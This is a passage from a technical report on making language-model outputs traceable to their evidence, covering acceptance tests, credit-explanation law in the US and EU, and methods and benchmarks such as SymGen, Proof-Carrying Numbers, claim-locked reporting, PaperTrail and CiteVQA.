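Some of the conditions are less demanding. An "everyday" explanation needs an account of the real world that appeals to the user, given what the user already knows. "You moved less because you were stressed" meets that condition. When Chari and colleagues studied how clinicians would use a diabetes decision-support system, everyday and contextual explanations made up more than half of those the clinicians needed. Everyday explanations are therefore among the types most in demand, yet they have the weakest evidence condition. A team that borrows the ontology would have to add its own test of whether an everyday explanation is true.

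Before a team can specify claims, it needs to know which ones users will want. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, found that a team can start learning this before there is any software to try. Thirteen employees of one company read step-by-step descriptions of how people use two programs and noted where they wanted an explanation. They produced 153 needs, and the largest group, 67, concerned how the system behaves. Two experienced coders agreed on the category of a need about 76% of the time. People may disagree just as much when sorting claims into types, so a specification should include examples of borderline cases.

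### Acceptance tests that change the evidence

An acceptance test is one that a system must pass before its owner accepts it for use. For grounding, the most informative tests change the evidence record and observe whether the explanation changes with it. Starting from the day of 2,100 recorded steps, a team could run the following:

| Change to the evidence record | Required result |
|---|---|
| Raise one step record from 150 to 450 | The count rises to 2,400 |
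| Delete all of the day's step records | The count and the comparison disappear, and the app reports that it has no reliable count |
| Delete the records between 1 and 3 p.m. | The app reports this gap as well as the evening one |
| Restore the evening's records | The missing-data sentence disappears, and the count and comparison use the whole day |
| Change the following day's records | Nothing changes |
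| Add an exam to the user's calendar | Nothing changes |
| Enter 25.67 hours of sleep | The app refuses to display the figure |

Each test detects a different fault. A model that makes up plausible figures will probably still give one after the records are deleted. An app that has linked a figure to the wrong date will change its output when the following day's records change. The calendar test checks whether a model turns extra context into a story, a problem Zhu and colleagues noted in their audit.

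The same approach works for claims about the world. A team can include the date swap that Abbas and colleagues used in a release test. The product should give the new date or report a conflict, and it should not repeat the old date while citing the edited passage. Testers should use both small and large changes, because the size of the change affected the results in that experiment.

A language model may word the same explanation differently each time, so a test that compares whole texts would fail whenever a word was replaced by a synonym. The test should instead extract the figures, dates and claims and compare those.

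One clean run also proves little. If an explanation fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A team therefore needs around 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and around 3,000 for 0.1%. The result applies only to the kinds of days the team tested. If ordinary code inserts the figure, the output doesn't vary between runs, so the team can test unusual records instead of repeating the same ones.

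Passing these tests shows that the explanation depends on the record, but that isn't enough for a loan refusal. When a tester changes the debt in the file given to the explanation writer, the text may change even if the lender's software based the refusal on postcode. To test the stated reason, the tester has to intervene on the software that made the decision.

### US credit law

Lending rules in the United States already require the reasons given for refusing credit to be faithful. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to receive them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe factors "actually considered or scored" by the lender.

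Several details of the commentary resemble requirements in a grounding specification. If a lender uses a scoring system followed by a human review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, so the lender needs to know which stage that was. The lender may not give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough information to decide. It must also disclose a factor it actually used, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The rule thus puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, while fluent language models tend to do the opposite.

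The CFPB also accepts more than one method for choosing the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 85 and an applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
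|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 24 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant's largest shortfalls are debt (15 points) and payment history (10). Compared with all applicants, they are debt (18) and length of residence (14). The two reasons in a letter would therefore depend on the method, and either pair would be acceptable. The applicant also can't learn from these reasons what would have changed the outcome. Raising the debt score to 35 would bring the total to 75, which is still a refusal. The lender can simply write "length of residence" and doesn't have to say whether it was too short or too long.

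This duty remains in force, although the law around it has changed. The CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, its core changes are to remove liability for practices that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programmes. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that state laws are unaffected. The commentary's wording on reasons was still in place in August. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organizations sued over the changes in October, but their case concerns protections against discrimination.

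The CFPB withdrew two circulars on how lenders that use algorithms must explain their decisions on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It also warned that methods that approximate a model after the fact need validation, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. Circular 2023-03 had told lenders not to pick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the true one. Lenders have lost a clear official reading of how Regulation B applies to machine learning, and applicants may find it harder to argue that an approximate reason is not good enough. But the withdrawal did not amend Regulation B, and nothing in its commentary exempts a lender because its model is hard to explain.

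The source of information can also matter legally. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender must tell an applicant if it based a refusal on information from outside the application and the lender's own files. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. A lender that stores the rental history without its source can't determine which rights apply.

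Colorado will go further on data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and offer a way to correct errors. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the state has adopted rules that cover both activities. A full list of the data would let an applicant find a wrong figure, but it won't show why the bank refused unless the bank also marks which items led to the refusal.

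### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

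The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. In the scoring example, the applicant would then learn that a better debt score alone wouldn't have been enough, which the US notice can leave out. A company that invokes trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The judgment is a binding interpretation of existing law, so this duty doesn't depend on the EU AI Act.

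Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from an organization that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring. People have this right when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most for decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which the data protection rules may not cover.

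The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For credit scoring, it describes only the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. A lender's log could therefore comply with the Act and still lack what someone would need to check a stated reason a year later.

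These duties are not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical force until those requirements apply.

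A sleep tracker sold for general wellbeing normally falls outside all of these rules, because it isn't used to grant credit or make decisions with legal effects. Whoever writes its specification largely decides whether it may report that a user was stressed.

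## How can a system guarantee that the numbers and quotations it shows come from its records?

The specification for the sleep tracker requires the app to display the sum of the raw step records. A language model that reads the records and types out a total will often get it right, but the total isn't guaranteed to be correct. To guarantee that, the system has to use ordinary code to put the figure on the screen or check it just before display. The model can still choose what to mention and write the words around the figure.

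### Field names in place of values

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, introduced a method called SymGen. It starts with data in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. For the tracker, the data might be:

`{"steps": 2100, "recorded_until": "6 p.m."}`

The prompt tells the model to write a field's name in double braces wherever it would otherwise write the value:

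`You walked {{steps}} steps by {{recorded_until}}.`

A parser, a small program that reads this notation, looks up each name and fills in the value. The user sees "You walked 2100 steps by 6 p.m." The model never types the figure, so it can't mistype it. The parser also tracks which field each value came from, so a user who hovers over "2100" can see its source. This link exists as soon as the model writes the sentence, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

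Inserting values takes some care with grammar and position. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a system for writing artificial medical notes in which the program, not the model, adds grammatical endings, such as turning the German surname Fehling into Fehlings. The program also records its position in the text just before and just after it writes each value. These positions identify exactly which characters came from which field.

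SymGen has two variants. In the direct variant, the model writes the text with field names from the start. In the indirect variant, it first writes ordinary prose and then rewrites it with field names, which takes about twice as many tokens. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the indirect variant only with GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 couldn't follow it reliably.

Using field names had mixed effects on text quality. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4's short biographies of fictional people overlapped more with the reference texts when it used field names (BLEU scores of 36.8 for direct and 37.6 for indirect, against 32.4 for ordinary prose), but its basketball summaries overlapped slightly less. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers to 32 questions about company finances fell from 94% to 66% with the direct variant. GPT-4 gave only two fewer acceptable answers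 with the direct variant and one fewer with the indirect.

Depending on the model and the task, between 0% and 4% of texts contained at least one reference to a field that doesn't exist, and the parser printed "undefined" in its place. A real interface should instead show the fallback text in its specification, such as "No reliable step count for this day".

### How often does the model name the right field?

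Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 20 basketball games, whose statistics contain many small numbers. Three of the researchers made 9,068 judgements about whether a reference in the direct variant's summaries pointed to the field that the sentence was about. The references were right 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4.

They compared this with text matching, which searches the finished summary for each value in the data and links every match to that field. Its links were right only 35.40% and 46.10% of the time. If one player has seven rebounds and another has seven assists, matching can't tell which of them a "7" refers to. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that writes research reports, still uses text matching to score a report's numbers. It searches for each number in the sources cited nearby and then, if necessary, in any source cited anywhere in the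 report. This can expose an invented dollar figure, but a "7" is likely to appear somewhere in thirty sources by chance, so finding one is very weak evidence that the report's number is correct.

An accuracy of 99.52% still leaves errors in long texts. If a summary has 40 references and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.9952⁴⁰, or about 17.5%. The test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and there seems to be no published rerun on current models. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a sleep log or loan file may have more confusing field names than a basketball table.

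### Checking a number at the moment of display

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) lets the model write the number itself, unlike SymGen, and has a program check it before display. The paper's main example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, which the World Bank puts at 5.7%.

When a user asks for that figure, a retrieval program returns a record with seven parts: an identifier, the indicator, the country or other entity, the time, the value, the unit, and metadata such as the dataset version. Here the record is ⟨"clm_7ef6", GDP growth, PHL, 2024, 5.7, %, *m*⟩. PCN calls this record a "claim", but in this report's terms it is an item in the evidence record.

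The prompt requires the model to put every number it takes from the data inside a tag with the record's identifier:

`<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`

A verifier then finds the record and compares the two values under a policy, which sets how closely they must match:

| Policy | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the stored value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounding | both values are the same after rounding to a set precision | 6 for 5.7, at whole numbers |
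| Alias | it equals the stored value after a permitted change of scale | 2.1 thousand for 2,100 |
| Tolerance | it is within a set margin and the text includes a word such as "about" | about 5.8 for 5.7, with a margin of 0.1 |

A number that passes gets a verification mark, and one that fails gets a warning. An untagged number appears without a mark, so if the model writes a plain "5.7%", the user sees the right figure but no sign that it was checked.

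In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact policy produced a warning even though the figure was correctly rounded. The rounding policy can let wrong figures through because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. At whole-number precision, a displayed 6.4% would pass against a stored 5.7%. Rounding only the stored value and requiring the displayed number to equal the result would be safer.

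Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. The most important are that every verified number matches a record under the policy, and that a number with a missing tag, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison never counts as verified. Making the policy stricter can't add to the set of verified numbers. A model can't mark a number as verified by writing a tick or the word "verified", because only the display program assigns that status. But a tick in ordinary text might still fool a reader, so the interface should remove it.

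The proofs are short because the verifier only looks up a record and compares two numbers. They don't show how useful the protocol is in practice, which depends on how often models use the tags. Solatorio gives no measured evaluation, reporting only that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall", and leaves studies of how people react to the marks to future work. An app with a narrow purpose can avoid the problem of untagged numbers by refusing to display any sentence with a digit outside a tag, but this also removes some correct sentences.

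### Quotation by pointer

The same division of labour works for quotations. The model names a passage, and a program copies that passage from the stored document. Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern under the name Deterministic Quoting, and notes that it was hard to build until model providers offered it as a built-in feature.

Anthropic's version splits each document into sentences. The model answers in its own words and adds short pointers, which the software turns into the exact text and its location. In one example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model answers "green", the software attaches the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. For a PDF, the location is a page range. The model can't cite anything smaller than a sentence unless the developer divides the document differently.

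In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A later version describes the same mechanism but omits that sentence. It also warns developers who extract fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. A valid pointer ensures only that the passage exists and is copied exactly. Whether the passages support each claim, as Anthropic describes them, depends on the model having picked the right ones.

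Even an exact copy will be wrong if the stored text contains errors. In Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a set of worked examples, the model cites a PDF in which a line break splits the word "self-improvement". The extraction software put a control character at the break, and the displayed quotation reads "selfimprovement". The missing hyphen is harmless, but a missing minus sign or decimal point would change a number. A scanned PDF without extractable text can't be cited at all.

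Other providers leave more of the work to the developer or to the model:

- OpenAI's *Citation formatting* recommends that the model write only a source identifier and that the developer's code turn it into a link or highlighted lines. The sample prompt tells the model never to invent identifiers. That is only an instruction, so the code has to reject any identifier that isn't on the list. OpenAI warns that models make more citation errors with unfamiliar formats, especially on hard tasks or at low reasoning effort.
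- Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes citations that give the start and end of a span in the answer, along with the source document. In the default mode, the model writes the whole answer before it adds any citations. In the "fast" mode, it adds them as it writes, with slightly less precision.
- citeformer, an open-source library, restricts the model's output format so that a citation can only be a whole number between 1 and the number of sources. This turns OpenAI's instruction into a rule that the model can't break, although it can still choose the wrong number.

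None of these functions shows that the cited passage influenced the answer. In Cohere's default mode, for example, the model chooses its citations after the answer is complete. Cohere says that fast citations appear when the model uses a source, but its documentation reports no test of this.

An exact quotation can also accompany a false answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, the first line of an employee handbook allows remote work up to three days a week, and the second line allows more with a manager's approval. If an assistant tells an employee that four days are impossible and cites the first line, the pointer is valid and the quotation is exact, but the answer is wrong.

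### A true value in a false sentence

Numbers have the same weakness. Suppose the Philippine economy grew by 5.5% in 2023, and the model writes "Growth fell to 5.7% in 2024". The 5.7 matches its record, so PCN marks it as verified, even though growth rose. SymGen would insert the same 5.7. Neither method checks the word "fell", which makes the sentence false. The mark may make matters worse if readers take it to cover the whole sentence, a risk that Solatorio acknowledges.

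A program can check the direction if it treats the comparison as a separate claim. With the values for both years, it can choose "rose" or "fell" itself. The sleep tracker's "below your usual" already works this way, because the specification gives the comparison its own evidence and test.

A system can show the correct number from the wrong field when two fields hold the same value. Suppose a wristband records 90 minutes of deep sleep and 90 minutes awake. If the model uses the field for time awake in a sentence about deep sleep, the number is correct but links to the wrong row. Reading the output won't reveal the error, but an acceptance test that changes one of the two values will. PCN's check has a similar gap because it compares values and ignores the surrounding words, so "Vietnam grew by 5.7%" would pass with a tag that points to the Philippine record. An interface can reduce the risk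 by printing the record's country, indicator and year beside the number, which makes a mismatch visible.

Many useful numbers, such as totals, differences and averages, are not in the data. SymGen lets the model put a calculation inside the braces, for example to add a team's points in the first two quarters. The program does the arithmetic, but the model still chooses the formula and could add the wrong quarters without causing an error. On a set of school maths problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 got 75% right with SymGen, compared with 64% when it reasoned in ordinary text and 79.5% when it wrote a separate program. Many of SymGen's errors were plausible but wrong formulas.

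PCN doesn't yet cover derived figures. Solatorio proposes to extend it by checking fixed functions of stored values. Until then, an app can calculate the figures it expects to need, store each with its formula and inputs, and give it an identifier like any other record. The formula must also specify when to round. If growth rose from 5.545% to 5.692%, the interface would show 5.5% and 5.7%. The increase is 0.1 percentage points if the program subtracts before rounding and 0.2 if it rounds first.

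Even when a number or quotation comes from the records, the words around it may not. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, but the record gives a value for 2024 without indicating that it is a projection. The verifier objected to the rounding, but under a looser policy it would have marked the figure as verified despite the unsupported word "projected". Similarly, in one of Anthropic's examples, a customer asks for a tracking number, and the model cites two sentences from a help page, then adds without a citation that the order "likely hasn't shipped yet". That is a sensible guess, but the help page contains no information about this order.

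Causal claims are the most serious case. A bank could use SymGen to write "We refused the loan because your debt is {{debt}}", and the debt would always match the applicant's file, but there would still be no evidence that the debt was the reason for the refusal.

### Fixing the claim before the model writes

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this gap. In the study, two 2026 models, kimi-k2.6 and deepseek-v4-pro, reported statistical results in several ways. In one, called a hybrid template, the model selects values for predefined slots and a program turns the slots into text. This resembles SymGen but isn't a test of it, because here the model supplies the values itself and can invent them, whereas a SymGen model names a field.

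A reviewer checked whether reports on 30 clinical trials gave the right direction, such as an increase or a decrease, without knowing which method had produced each report. The hybrid template reversed the direction in 17 of the 119 reports that stated one clearly (14.3%), and free writing did so in 14 of 117 (12.0%). The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that the slots reduced these errors. In a larger set of 800 reports per method, 2.5% of the hybrid template's reports contained an invented statistic, compared with 5.9% for free writing.

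A check on the finished text may not catch a reversal either. In one trial, the model used the right numbers but reported a fall in a measurement as a rise, and FActScore gave the report a perfect 1.00. In another trial, a correct statement that a value rose from 2.77 to 5.76 scored 0.00.

Fan and colleagues propose to settle each claim before the model writes anything. Their method, claim-locked reporting, works in steps:

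1. A program turns the results into a list of permitted claims. Each entry has a pointer to its evidence, its numbers, its direction and a limit on how strongly the report may word it. If the pointer leads nowhere, the claim doesn't go on the list.
2. A second program checks each entry for known risks, such as a missing adjustment, and a third lowers the permitted strength or removes the claim. They can never make a claim stronger.
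3. A renderer writes the numbers and directions directly from the list.
4. The model writes only the connecting sentences, with a list of phrases it must avoid.

One of their examples shows why checking the numbers isn't enough. In a study of brain scans, 10,041 connections differed between obese people and people of normal weight. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, only 8 still differed, which is unsurprising because they had used the same index to form the groups. A report that gives only the first number can make the difference look like an effect of obesity in its own right, even though the number would pass any check. The claim-locked version stores both counts as one claim, requires cautious wording and forbids the phrase "independent obesity effect".

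With this method, none of the 116 reports that stated a clear direction reversed it, and the 800 reports contained no invented statistics. The reports also varied less between runs. On the brain-scan data, the overlap between the numbers in different runs was 98.5%, compared with 61.1% for the hybrid template. Much of that gain came from giving the model a fixed list of claims, since the overlap was already 85.0% when the model had the list but still wrote the numbers itself. The method was also faster, with a median of 77 seconds per report, compared with 124 for the hybrid template.

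The zero for reversals is less impressive than it looks, because the program copied each direction from a label that human annotators had supplied. A deployed app would have to calculate the direction correctly first. The 120 reports per method also came from only 30 trials, so the 14.3% is a rough estimate. The connecting sentences remained a problem. Reviewers of the brain-scan reports found an average of 0.53 pieces of unsupported content in each claim-locked text, compared with 2.33 for the hybrid template and 1.65 for free writing.

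A developer can remove that weakness by keeping the language model out of the live system. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language models write the code for a rule-based text generator, which people can inspect and correct before anyone uses it. On the paper's automatic measures, the generator's output resembled human-written text more closely than output from a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but less closely than output from a model trained for the task. This design may be better for a sleep tracker that makes only a dozen kinds of claim, since a developer can test every sentence pattern in advance. However, the generator can't answer questions that its rules don't cover, and it needs data that are already organized into fields.

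## How can claims in free prose be tied to the sources that support them?

Fixed sentence patterns suit a sleep tracker, but not an assistant that answers whatever a researcher asks about a set of papers. A claim such as "Larger crews make a Mars base more resilient" isn't stored in a data field, so a program can't copy it into a pattern. The system has to either choose the evidence before a model writes the sentence or look for it afterward.

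Looking for it afterwards usually takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Find passages that might support each claim.
3. Judge whether they do.
4. Store a binding from the claim to the passage.
5. Mark the claims for which no passage was good enough.

### PaperTrail's architecture

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) describe a system that follows these steps for questions about scientific papers. They tried it on four papers about Mars exploration.

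Most of the work on the papers happens before anyone asks a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads them paragraph by paragraph and lists their claims. The prompt requires each claim to make a single assertion, stay faithful to the text, be checkable and make sense on its own. For example, "It supports 50 people" would have to become "The pioneering Mars base supports 50 people".

A program then searches the paper for sentences that might support each claim. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compares two of them by cosine similarity:

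cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. A sentence that scores above 0.75 becomes candidate evidence, as do the sentences before and after it. The program saves every claim in a file with its evidence, citation and section name.

When a user asks a question, one model call writes an answer with the papers in its input. A second call splits the answer into claims and any evidence it gives for them, and a program locates each one in the text. Because the splitting is separate from the writing, the method works with answers from any model.

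The system then matches the answer's claims with the stored paper claims. It ranks the paper claims by their similarity to the user's question, and the model picks the relevant ones. The model then pairs these with any claims in the answer that mean the same thing. Finally, a program flags the answer's evidence as potentially unsupported if its similarity to the papers' evidence is below 0.55. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose this threshold by trying values on five examples, and kept it lenient to avoid too many false alarms.

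A similarity threshold is a weak test of support because the score mainly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "The base supports 50 people" and "The base supports 500 people" share almost all their words, so their embeddings will probably be very close. Judging support therefore depends mostly on the language model that pairs the claims.

A binding for a prose claim could look like this:

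`{"answer_characters": [112, 168], "source": "paper 2", "section": "Results", "passage": 41, "support": "full"}`

The last field is useful because a passage often supports only part of a claim, and a bare link hides that.

A query takes about 90 seconds on average, mainly because the model calls run one after another. An interface could display the answer immediately and add the links when they are ready, but people would then read the text before it had been checked.

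### What does "unsupported" mean?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the claim extractor on 50 paragraphs from SciClaimHunt, a set of claims taken from research papers, and on 50 abstracts from BioClaimDetect, a biomedical set. An extracted claim matched a reference claim if their similarity was above 0.9. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match a reference claim, and recall is the share of reference claims that the extractor found.

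| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BioClaimDetect | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The precision figures are probably too low. In BioClaimDetect, people marked whole sentences as claims, so when the extractor correctly splits a sentence into smaller claims, some of them match no marked claim. The recall of 0.62 is also uncertain, because an older language model, Llama-2-13B, wrote SciClaimHunt's reference claims.

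Recall matters more to someone who sees the label "unsupported". If the extractor misses a claim in a paper, an answer that repeats the claim has nothing to match, so the system flags it as unsupported. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 claims, the papers support 90 of them, and the matching step makes no mistakes. With a recall of 0.88, the system matches about 79 of the supported claims and misses 11. It then flags 21 claims, just over half of them wrongly. With a recall of 0.62, it flags 44, about three-quarters of them wrongly.

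The real rate could be better than this, since papers often repeat their main points. It could also be worse, because the shortlist depends on the question and may contain no match for a correct remark on a side issue, and because the matching step will make some mistakes. The offline evaluation covers only extraction, so it doesn't measure the labels' error rate. "No matching passage found" would describe the result more accurately than "unsupported".

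Claims that combine sources are especially likely to get a false warning, because PaperTrail looks for equivalent claims in the sources. For example, one of the Mars papers describes a base designed for 50 people, and another describes a settlement designed for 36. "The first design houses 14 more people than the second" follows from the two papers, but neither contains an equivalent claim. Comparisons like this are a large part of what researchers want from such a tool.

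Human assessment can have the same problem. In RAGTIME, an evaluation of systems that write reports with citations, assessors judge whether each cited document supports its sentence fully, partially or not at all. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. The sentence about the 14 extra people would fail if it cited both papers. It would be better to split it into three claims. Each of the two capacities is bound to a passage, and the difference is bound to the two capacities, which a program can subtract.

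### Finding what an answer leaves out

PaperTrail can show relevant facts that an answer omits. An ordinary citation can't, because it leads from a sentence in the answer to a source. PaperTrail has a list of the papers' claims and checks the ones relevant to the question against the answer. It labels any without a match "omitted", and a bar shows the share of relevant claims that the answer includes.

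An answer can mislead by omission even when every citation is correct, as with the brain-scan report that gives only the unadjusted count. For example, an answer might give a paper's cost estimate for a Mars base but leave out the launch prices it assumes.

If the extractor misses a claim, the system can't list it as omitted. A long list of omissions also isn't necessarily a fault, since a short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain. The coverage bar counts a minor detail and a decisive caveat equally, and a model could raise its score by padding its answer. The extra information may not change what people do. In a study of 26 researchers, PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model but did not change how much of its text they kept.

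### How often do models point to the right place?

A model may read scans, slides and reports full of tables as images, in which case the evidence for a claim is a region of a page. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models could find these regions, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. Each model had to answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence.

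An automated process wrote the questions and identified the evidence needed to answer them. It hid one element at a time, such as a paragraph or a table, and asked a model the question again. If the model then failed, the element counted as necessary.

A response passes only if both the answer and the location are right. The answer must score at least 4 out of 5 from a judge model. For the location, either the judge must score the cited regions at least 4 for how well they support the answer, or the boxes must match at least 60% of the crucial elements. A box matches an element if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover.

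| Model | Mean answer score (out of 100) | Answer and location both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The first column is an average score that gives partial credit for half-right answers, while the second is a pass rate. GPT-5.4's fall from 87.1 to 59.0 therefore doesn't mean that 28% of its answers were right but badly cited. Comparing models is safer. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus answered about equally well, but the Gemini model passed more than four times as often, which suggests that answer quality doesn't reliably predict citation quality.

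Ma and colleagues also found that imprecise edges on the models' boxes explained only 1% to 5% of the failures, while boxes on the wrong page or element explained 35% to 52%. Most of the remaining failures were wrong answers. The researchers concluded that models often answer correctly while citing the wrong evidence.

Open models identify evidence poorly partly because they are asked for its coordinates. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, gave six open models 719 of the same questions and had them quote their evidence word for word. A program divided each page into blocks and used embeddings to match each quotation to a block. The models found 26–47% of the necessary evidence with quotations, compared with at most 8% with coordinates. The share of correct answers that had poor evidence fell from 82–97%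 to 39–65%, and five of the six models answered about as well as before.

This is consistent with the breakdown of failures, because a box with bad coordinates can land on the wrong element even if the model identified the right one. When citing by coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right page for 31% of the necessary evidence, but its boxes overlapped even slightly with the right element for only 6%. A developer who uses an open model should therefore ask it for a quotation and let a program locate that quotation in the source. The problem is smaller for the best commercial models, since Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview found 69% of the crucial elements in single documents when citing by coordinates.

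The quotation method can hide an invented quotation, because the program assigns a block to every quotation and so links the invented one to a real, plausible-looking part of the document. Liu and colleagues report that a program can use the similarity score to reject doubtful matches.

In a later approach, *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a lead model divides the question into parts, separate model calls each examine one page, and the lead model combines the results. On 1,175 CiteVQA questions, this raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from at most 55% to 66%. The average overlap between its cited regions and the correct ones rose from 12% to 16%, which is still low. Separating the pages mainly keeps irrelevant ones from distracting the model. When the number of irrelevant pages increased from 2 to 32, three open models lost about 15 points of accuracy if they read all the pages together,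 but only 2 points with the new method. Running the calls in parallel reduced the time for a query with 32 extra pages to 16 seconds, about a quarter of the time needed to run them in sequence.

These scores use different measures and can't be compared with the 76.0. Neither follow-up tested a newer flagship model on the full set, so 76.0 still appears to be the highest published result on the original test. Very small models do badly even when they are given the answer and only have to locate the evidence for it. *DocAttriBench* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.2% to 10.6% for the boxes drawn by three models with two billion parameters.

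Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that citation quality peaked when models cited paragraphs. Single sentences often lacked the context needed to support a claim, and whole documents added distracting material. "It rose by 12%", for example, supports very little without the sentence before it. An interface could link the claim to the paragraph and highlight the key sentence, so that the reader still has little text to check.

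### Choosing the evidence before writing

In the claim-locked reports of Fan and colleagues, each statistical claim was settled before the model wrote anything. Each sentence of free prose can likewise be tied to its sources before the model writes it. *LAQuer* (2025) describes an earlier method, Attribute First, in which the model highlights relevant passages, groups them into one set for each planned sentence, and then writes each sentence from its set.

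This is stricter than retrieving documents before writing, which most citation systems already do. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the approaches that rely on external evidence retrieved it before writing, and 18% looked for it afterward. If a model receives ten documents and then writes freely, nothing determines which passage each sentence comes from.

In *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a small program for each sentence of the answer. An instruction such as `fusion(S2, S101)` combines two numbered source sentences, and other operations paraphrase, shorten or copy them. A model carries out the instruction, and S2 and S101 automatically become the sentence's citations.

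They compared this method with a prompt that asks the model to cite sentences as it writes. Their citation score measures both whether the sources fully support each statement and whether each citation is accurate. The new method raised the score from 54.2 to 79.4 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and from 54.0 to 82.8 on LFQA, which needs long answers. Citing while writing left 16% of sentences on ASQA and 36% on LFQA without a citation, while the new method left none.

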